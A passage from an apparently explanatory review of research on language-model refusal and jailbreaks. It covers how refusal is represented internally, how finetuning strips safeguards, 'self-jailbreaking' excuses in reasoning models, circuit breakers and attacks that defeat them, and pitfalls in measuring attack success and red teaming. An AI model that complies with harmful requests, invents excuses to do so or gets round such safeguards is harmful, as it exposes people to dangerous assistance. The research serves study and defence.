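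Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile this with the simpler account. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete ones and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these refusals differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, though the style of refusal varied. This shared effect was not the whole mechanism, because without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

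Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied successful jailbreaks instead of refusals. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 kinds of attack, and ran them on five open models. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, that used a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, where guessing would score 50%. On a kind of attack left out of training, average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing. Different kinds of attack apparently succeed through different internal features, so a detector trained on known jailbreaks may miss a new kind.

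Kirch and colleagues also argue that some of these features are non-linear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, which measures one direction, while a non-linear probe can respond to particular combinations of activations. When they used probes to shift the models' activations, the non-linear probes changed behaviour more strongly and reliably than the linear ones. Their other evidence is weaker, because the best non-linear probes were only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than linear ones when transferred from one layer to another.

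### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may comply with a harmful request because it does not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations were grouped with those for other harmful requests at the first point and with those for accepted requests at the second.

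Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but shifting them along the refusal direction usually did not. So the two directions play different roles, even though either can make a model refuse.

Some jailbreaks weakened refusal in these models but left the harmfulness signal strong. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), however, had found a weaker harmfulness signal after successful jailbreaks in most of the models it tested. These findings can both be right, because different attacks can have different effects. *HARC* (2026) reports that a well-known role-play prompt suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, an automated rewording attack lowered the harmfulness signal, and an attack disguised as computer code lowered both.

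Of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, competing objectives seem the better explanation when a model registers harm and still complies, while mismatched generalization seems more likely when the harmfulness signal itself falls. The code attack suggests that both causes can operate in one prompt. For the role-play and rewording attacks, *HARC* also found that the refusal signal returned strongly once the model was answering, but too late to stop it from complying, as one would expect if safety training mostly shapes the opening of an answer.

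### How later training erodes refusal

Customers often finetune a finished model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), also led by Xiangyu Qi, tested whether this weakens refusals when nobody intends it to. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on popular collections of harmless instructions, with one pass through each collection. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got the worst rating.

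| Model and harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Adding safety examples to the training data helped only partly. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% with 500 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000, both far above the original 5.5%. A deliberate attack that trained the model on a small set of harmful examples raised the rate to about 90%.

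Qi and colleagues later found that training on harmful examples mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which helps explain why a small amount of this training can undo refusal. They designed a finetuning method that keeps the probabilities of those tokens close to their original values. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests with ordinary finetuning and 4.6% with the new method. After training on a harmless summarising task, the rates were 23.4% and 3.2%, and the model summarised almost equally well either way. It learned less mathematics with the new method, answering 37.4% of problems correctly instead of 41.7%.

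Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that finetuning can destroy the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic while leaving the models able to give detailed, high-quality answers. They also report that more recent models appear even more vulnerable.

After their harmless training, the reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied generated excuses for complying with harmful requests. When asked how to steal customers' card details, for instance, a model might assume the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. It occurred in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and in more than 85% of cases the reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal. One model learned to do this from only 1,000 training examples, in which the researchers found none of the typical excuses.

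Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered by measuring activity along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm, in 102 hand-checked cases from one 7-billion-parameter model. A sentence containing an excuse raised compliance by 3.1 on their scale and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, compliance changed by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1, neither distinguishable from zero. When they strengthened the perception of harm after an excuse, the model started refusing again.

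The reasoning before the excuse was the same each time, so the comparison is good evidence that excuses help cause compliance. But excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful harmful answers, depending on the model, which means much of the compliance had other causes. After a small amount of safety training restored refusals, excuses still appeared in about 37% of the reasoning that ended in a safe answer.

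Zhao and colleagues found that malicious finetuning also left models' internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, even though it made them accept harmful requests. They propose using that signal to detect dangerous requests. On requests disguised by persuasion, one model's signal identified 75%, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety classifier.

### What this means for open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose how its answers begin, change its activations and train it further. Arditi and colleagues estimate that disabling refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. They argue that their discovery did not substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models, since people could already remove refusals by finetuning.

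Refusal training still stops an open-weight model from giving dangerous answers to people who ask carelessly or who lack the skill or the wish to alter it. But it should count for very little in an estimate of what a determined group could do. A developer deciding whether to release a model's parameters would do better to consider what the model can do without refusals. Murphy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and extend it to models that customers can finetune through a company's service. They advise developers to treat releasing either kind of model as also releasing an equally capable "evil twin".

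A company that hosts finetuning can screen the data, add safety examples and limit how much training changes the first tokens of the model's responses. Screening is only a partial solution, because harmless data can also weaken refusal. With an open-weight model, whoever does the training decides whether to use any of these measures, and someone who only wants a better summariser may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

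Lasting protection for an open-weight model would have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, as data filtering aims to do, or make that knowledge hard to restore, as tamper resistance aims to do. Researchers have also recovered dangerous knowledge from models that went through unlearning, which is meant to delete it.

### Can finetuning go deeper?

Most of this evidence comes from models with ordinary refusal training, so the shallow change might be a fault of that training rather than of finetuning in general. The improvement from Qi and colleagues' 256 examples supports this interpretation. Other researchers have tried to change the model's internal processing directly.

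Sheshadri and colleagues used *latent adversarial training*, in which an artificial attacker disturbs the model's activations during training. Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a request *x* into activations, and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer. Training alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harmful}}\big),\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

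The loss 𝓛 is small when the model is likely to give the stated answer. First, the attacker looks for the disturbance *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that makes a harmful answer most likely. Then training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* so that it refuses despite the disturbance. This trains the model to refuse in internal states that no prompt in the training data would have produced.

Combining this with related training methods reduced the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful start to the answer from 48.8% to 6.8% on Llama-3-8B, and that of attacks using automatically found text from 19.7% to 0.9%. General knowledge scores fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively hard.

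Newer methods target specific weaknesses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) suppresses the refusal direction during training so the model must learn to refuse without it. *HARC* trains the model so that harm recognition and refusal occur together, both while it processes the request and while it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) works with the tendency of safety training to act early by having the model assess the request and record a decision before answering. The tuned and untuned models differ throughout the assessment, and the difference peaks around the decision instead of in the first few tokens.

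*Circuit breakers* come closest to an attempt at removal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves a model's harmful states reachable once an attacker gets past the refusal. Their method trains the model so that its activations on harmful text lie at right angles to the original ones, which makes it break off or write nonsense. A second part of the training keeps activations on harmless text as they were. Since the method targets the harmful output, it does not need examples of every attack that might produce it.

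Across ten tests, nine of them attacks not used in the training, the average harmful compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Conversation scores barely changed. An earlier version of Mistral trained against one specific attack averaged 31.7%, with a clear loss of quality.

One of the ten tests was a white-box attack on the numerical form in which a model receives its input, and it succeeded on only 9.6% of requests against the protected Llama model. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and reached 100%. He sees the original result as part of a recurring problem in which researchers test new defences too optimistically. He also notes that his own result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, so circuit breakers could still be valuable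 in a model that outsiders can only send text to. But the protected model evidently still had the harmful ability. Finetuning can reach beyond the first few tokens and make many attacks harder, at least in models of this size, but these experiments do not show that it can remove abilities learned in pretraining.

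## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured, and what can red teaming not show?

Schwinn's success against circuit breakers shows that a jailbreak result depends not only on the model but also on which harmful requests the testers used, how many tries they allowed, who graded the answers and what counted as harm.

### What an attack success rate counts

In a typical test, researchers take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack to each one and collect the model's answers. A grader, which may be a person, a word search or another model, then decides whether each answer is a success for the attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common form of the attack success rate (ASR) as

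$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th request, and *y*<sub>it</sub> is the model's answer to it on try *t*. *J* is the grader's verdict, which is 1 for a success, and *K* is the maximum number of tries per request. Each term in the sum is 1 if at least one try succeeds and 0 otherwise.

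This rate is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and gets one harmful answer to each request, the attack success rate is 100%, although 99% of the answers were harmless. Other researchers use the same name for the result of a single attempt per request, or for the share of all attempts that succeed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, what kinds of request matter and what the attacker can do. Two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same kind of probability. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival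 on the old one, a comparison that would be unfair however many patients took part.

### Which requests

AdvBench, a widely used early list, contains 520 requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of them were for bomb-making instructions. Other lists included questions that models answered without any jailbreak and questions that no model could answer, such as requests for classified information.

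Harmless requests on such a list make a model look unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of these requests had succeeded without a jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not.

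Two benchmarks from early 2024 gave researchers a more careful common standard. HarmBench has 320 harmful behaviours in seven categories and its own trained grader. StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 requests in six categories. Each request is specific enough to have a checkable answer, and leading models refused all of them when asked plainly. StrongREJECT includes only requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that publishing models' answers would do no harm. It is therefore a good test of whether models keep refusing ordinary forbidden questions, but a poor guide to how much a model could add to what a dangerous expert already knows.

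### How many tries

Suppose that a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With 392 tries it is 98%.

The number 392 comes from a study, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of the list's 160 requests, unmodified, 50 times to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, using an unusually random sampling setting. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different grader. Many of the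 requests were mild, which makes repetition more likely to succeed, but we still learn little from a jailbreak that barely outperforms repeating the request.

In practice, a jailbreak's chance of success varies between requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers on 1% of single tries. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of success. On the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 tries per request, the first model has given at least one harmful answer to about 63% of requests, and the second still to 1%. The single-try average is the same for both, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success grows with the number of tries.

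They also measured this growth without a jailbreak. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters refused all 50 of their unmodified requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, a grader that followed StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one success on 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. This is an old, small model, but the result fits the evidence that safety finetuning can make a harmful opening very unlikely without making it impossible.

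The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In one comparison, an attack that rewrites requests beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%. With fewer searches for the rewriting attack and more tries for the other, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%.

### Who grades the answers

The simplest grader searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. By this method, attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of Nguyen and colleagues' 150 cases, the highest rate of any attack, but under the StrongREJECT criteria their rate was 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

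A stricter grader would not always solve the problem. A classifier trained on human preferences, the third grader, scored the translation attacks at 62.7% and the fictional-scenario attack at zero, while the StrongREJECT criteria scored the fictional-scenario attack at 37.3%. The graders' scores depended on different features of the answers, so no single adjustment would make them agree.

StrongREJECT scores an answer for usefulness:

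$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the two ratings after each is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.63.

Souly and colleagues compared graders' scores with the median rating from five people on 1,361 answers. In the table, a positive error means the grader rated jailbreaks as more harmful than people did. Rank agreement is 1 when the grader puts the attacks in the same order as people and negative when it tends to reverse that order.

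| Grader | Average error (scale 0 to 1) | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, finetuned grader | −0.02 | 0.90 |

With the better grader, most of the 37 attacks that Souly and colleagues tried did much worse than earlier papers had reported. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models they tested, including GPT-4o.

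### How a good grader misleads

When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can give a misleading failure rate. The grader for a leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers and misses 23.6% of harmful ones. If it graded 10,000 answers, of which 100 were harmful, it would catch about 76 of those and wrongly flag about 228 of the other 9,900. Three quarters of the roughly 304 apparent successes would be false, and the reported rate would be about 3% when the true rate is 1%.

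Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches (here 76.4%) and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags (2.3%). For a model that truly fails half the time, the same grader would report about 39%. It overstates true rates below about 9% and understates higher ones, which makes strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

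A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the equation for *α*, but for well-protected models the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the reported rate is 3.04%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% would imply a true rate of 0.3%, while a false-positive rate of 1.8% would imply a true rate of 1.7%. People have to read the flagged answers to find out which ones are real jailbreaks.

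Repeated tries make at least one false positive more likely. If the grader's errors were independent, 100 harmless answers to one request would produce at least one false alarm about 90% of the time. A perfectly safe model could therefore get an attack success rate of about 90% in a test that counts an attack as successful when any answer is flagged.

A grader can also make different kinds of mistakes on different models, which distorts comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. There is some evidence that graders' mistakes differ between models in practice. The graders used to evaluate one attack often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models.

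### Does a harmful answer have to be correct?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal training but produce confident instructions that would not work, which may be useless to the attacker. HarmBench counts such a response as a success because its grader checks whether the model attempted the harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT's grader checks whether the answer is convincing, and a false answer can be convincing.

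*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that tries to check whether an answer is correct. It splits the answer into steps, compares each step with evidence from the web, checks whether the steps come in a workable order and then scores how far someone could follow them. The researchers tested it on 154 answers in which models deliberately gave wrong information while appearing to help. Five existing graders accepted 57% to 96% of these answers as jailbreaks, while the new one accepted 42%.

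They then re-examined answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The new grader rejected 51.0% of these labels in one benchmark, 34.7% in another, 22.1% in a third and none in the fourth. Each sample contained only 49 to 77 answers, and nobody independently checked whether the grader or the original label was correct when they disagreed.

The new grader is also not clearly better overall. On 262 human-labeled answers, it was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.0% for StrongREJECT. Its verdicts depend on the language model it uses. Replacing that model cut the share of deliberately wrong answers it accepted from about 42% to 18%. The firmest finding is that existing graders often accept false answers, but it is much less certain how many published successes are false.

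Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, warn of the opposite error, in which yes-or-no scoring treats a refusal that gives away part of the answer like a complete refusal. In 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found a success rate of 22.6% with yes-or-no scoring and a severity score of 52.7% when partial answers earned partial credit. The severity score does not mean that half the attacks succeeded.

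Their framework is also meant to identify which defence failed. It divides defences into four checkpoints, according to whether they act on the input or the output and whether they respond to literal wording or to intent. Attacks aimed at literal checks of the input had a weighted score of 13%, while those aimed at the two output checkpoints scored 72% to 79%. Such results could help a developer decide what to repair. But commercial developers keep their defences private, so Dhahbi and Thimmaraju had to infer which checkpoint failed from the kind of attack that worked.

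A developer testing whether its model follows its policy should count any answer to a forbidden request as a failure, even if the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues agree for some subjects, such as biological weapons. Someone estimating how much damage a jailbreak could do needs to know whether the answer works.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack can also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions whose answers are known, because few graders can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

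$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals do not count as wrong answers.

The largest tax was a 92% relative drop in accuracy. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had solved 94% of grade-school math problems solved only about 8% under the most damaging attack. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the loss came from the attack and that teaching the model to refuse had not damaged its math ability. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26% depending on the attack.

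Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking reduced the performance of larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, about as much as that of smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude models a year later and found that the more capable ones lost much less performance. This is probably partly because 19 of their 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, and stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

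Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder tasks. Across the Claude models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on a science test that requires a lot of reasoning and by 12.0% on one that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, since an attacker can choose a jailbreak that causes little loss, and the loss is shrinking as models improve.

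### What a clean record proves

A model that safely handles all 1,000 test requests drawn at random could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. At a 0.3% failure rate, the model would give about 3,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

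The calculation assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. That may be roughly true of ordinary users, but attackers choose their inputs and keep the ones that work. A test with no failures puts a bound only on the average failure rate. A model can have a low average failure rate, or a high average reward in training, and still respond disastrously to the particular input an attacker is looking for.

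For example, suppose one input in a billion always produces a harmful answer. A thousand random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. An attacker who finds it by searching can use it every time and post it online for others. More random tests would tighten the limit on how often ordinary users get harmful answers, but would do little to rule out this kind of attack. Testers can also search for bad inputs, but if they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched, and no standard formula turns that into a confidence level.

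### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can learn more from random tests by estimating how likely each request is to draw out a given behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this probability for each request in a small sample. It uses the highest probabilities to gauge how quickly risk falls off towards the extreme cases. It then applies extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods, to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

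*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the calculation for *n* future requests. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of requests whose risk is no higher than *τ*, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one request has risk above }\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of requests have at most a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, for instance, the chance of meeting at least one riskier request among 1,000 is about 63%. The researchers tested this forecasting method on 309 requests, each worded 25 ways. They used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to make the forecast and the rest to stand in for deployment, and report that the method could model the risk on prompts not used to make the forecast.

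These forecasts could warn a developer about failures that don't appear in a small test but are likely among millions of users. They assume that future requests will resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts that this will hold for many kinds of risk, and points out that searching for failures can turn up inputs too rare to occur in practice or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Forecasting is probably the better tool for accidental failures, but one popular post about a jailbreak can change what users send overnight, which would break the forecast's assumption.

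### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many developers test their defences on a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked against earlier models. A defence can block every jailbreak on the list and still fail against a small variation of one. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so grading errors do not explain the difference.

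The study is strong evidence that fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are. It does not show that the defences are worthless, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and measured whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. A defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week may still be useful to a company, especially if the company can detect and ban the attacker in the meantime. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence by itself, while a deployed system may combine several.

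Researchers learned the same lesson about image classifiers a decade earlier, when simple attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models are now worse in one respect, because automatic searches that worked well on images with little compute are slow and unreliable on text. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in 2023.

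### Human, automated and public red teaming

Skilled people are good at finding new kinds of attack because they can invent a situation, notice a partial refusal and change their approach. Nasr and colleagues note that experts still break models that automatic attacks have failed to break, and a 2024 study of human jailbreaks over several turns of conversation found the same gap between human and automatic attacks. But experts are expensive, and a small team tends to look where its members have experience. Even Ganguli and colleagues' large group of crowdworkers overlooked malicious code.

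Public testing brings in more ideas for attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Companies also pay outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties, and Zhu and colleagues drew some of their 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty. But public testers choose their own targets and effort, so their success rate does not estimate how often a typical attack works. If nobody wins a competition, the organisers still do not know how many capable people tried. A large crowd may also include few people who can judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous.

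Automated red teaming can run thousands of attacks in the same way on every new version of a model. The attacks have usually lacked variety, as Perez and colleagues found with the model they used to write test questions. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers generally either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work. An automated attacker also needs a reliable measure of success, or it will learn to produce attacks that the grader wrongly counts as successful.

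### Training an attacker by self-play

By 2026 an automated attacker could outperform people on at least one kind of task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection. In self-play training, GPT-Red was rewarded for causing failures, and a varied group of defending models was rewarded for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on some of its largest finetuning runs.

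OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios excluded from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13%. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5.

OpenAI greatly improved GPT-5.6's defences by training it on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it more likely to refuse legitimate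 requests.

The 0.05% is the success rate per attempt for an attacker whose methods the model had trained on. If attempts were independent, about 1,400 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. A new attacker might succeed more often. Self-play may also suit prompt injection unusually well, because a program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address. Checking whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous is harder, so the results may not fully apply to requests for harmful knowledge. OpenAI continues to use human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

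### Is red teaming security theater?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, in what the testers examined and with what resources, and in what the developers did with the results. They accepted that red teaming can be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They also noted that testers may not agree on what counts as a failure when the definition of a harm is disputed, as with stereotyping.

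One reply is that red teaming can be useful without producing a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues, who criticize most comparisons of attack success rates, say red teaming can serve as an "existence proof". A single working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, however the testers found it, and may reveal a danger nobody had thought of. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists discovering new risks as a purpose of outside testing, along with looking for gaps in existing protections and helping to create new automated tests. The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 is a more direct answer, because the attacks were used in training and the model then resisted them better.

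These replies defend red teaming as a way to find and fix faults, but they are weaker when a developer cites red teaming as evidence that few faults remain. The criticism applies most directly to public trust, which Ahmad and colleagues also list among the benefits of red teaming. Someone who hears only that experts tested a model for several weeks cannot tell whether they found little because the model was strong, because they made few attempts or because they used old attacks. To judge the developer's claim, an outsider would need to know the requests, the number of attempts, the testers' access, the grader's error rates, whether the attackers could adapt to the defence, and what the developer changed after the testers found failures.

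## How well do the best-protected models hold up?

Outside testers have reported seemingly opposite results on the strongest commercial systems. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In July 2026 FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none worked reliably. The results differ mostly because the two groups tested different models and searched for jailbreaks in very different ways.

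### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's protection by how long its experts take to find a strong universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must reliably draw out forbidden answers that are about as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

In its best-known comparison, the Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests for help with biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

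The roughly fortyfold increase is based on only two measurements, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it. If the two systems were equally well protected and each search had a constant chance of success per minute, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. Some of the increase could reflect a difference between companies, since the published comparison does not name the systems. The increase could also understate the progress, because the testers were improving too. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, says his team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric".

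According to the Institute, the gains followed extra safety training (such as deliberative alignment), additional monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

### Strong in one place, weak in another

The longest jailbreak times apply to a narrow set of requests. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their defences on biology, and some safeguards cover only that subject. The UK AI Security Institute adds that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to protect, because blocking them inconveniences honest users less. Coverage is uneven even within a protected subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

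This helps explain why public accounts of the same model can conflict. A company may truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while a user posts an offensive or dangerous answer the model gave on another subject.

The time needed to break a recent model also varies by developer, from about thirty minutes to five hours for the same kind of request, according to Davies. Open-weight models were much faster to break, for the reasons already given.

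### Does capability bring robustness?

Some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognize when someone was trying to misuse them. To check this, the Institute used data from the Agent Security Challenge, a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. Participants attacked models in a range of situations. The Institute measured each model's average resistance to a selection of these attacks and compared it with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

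The UK AI Security Institute reports an *R*² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31, and Davies confirms that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. But the trend is far too weak to explain a fortyfold difference in attack time.

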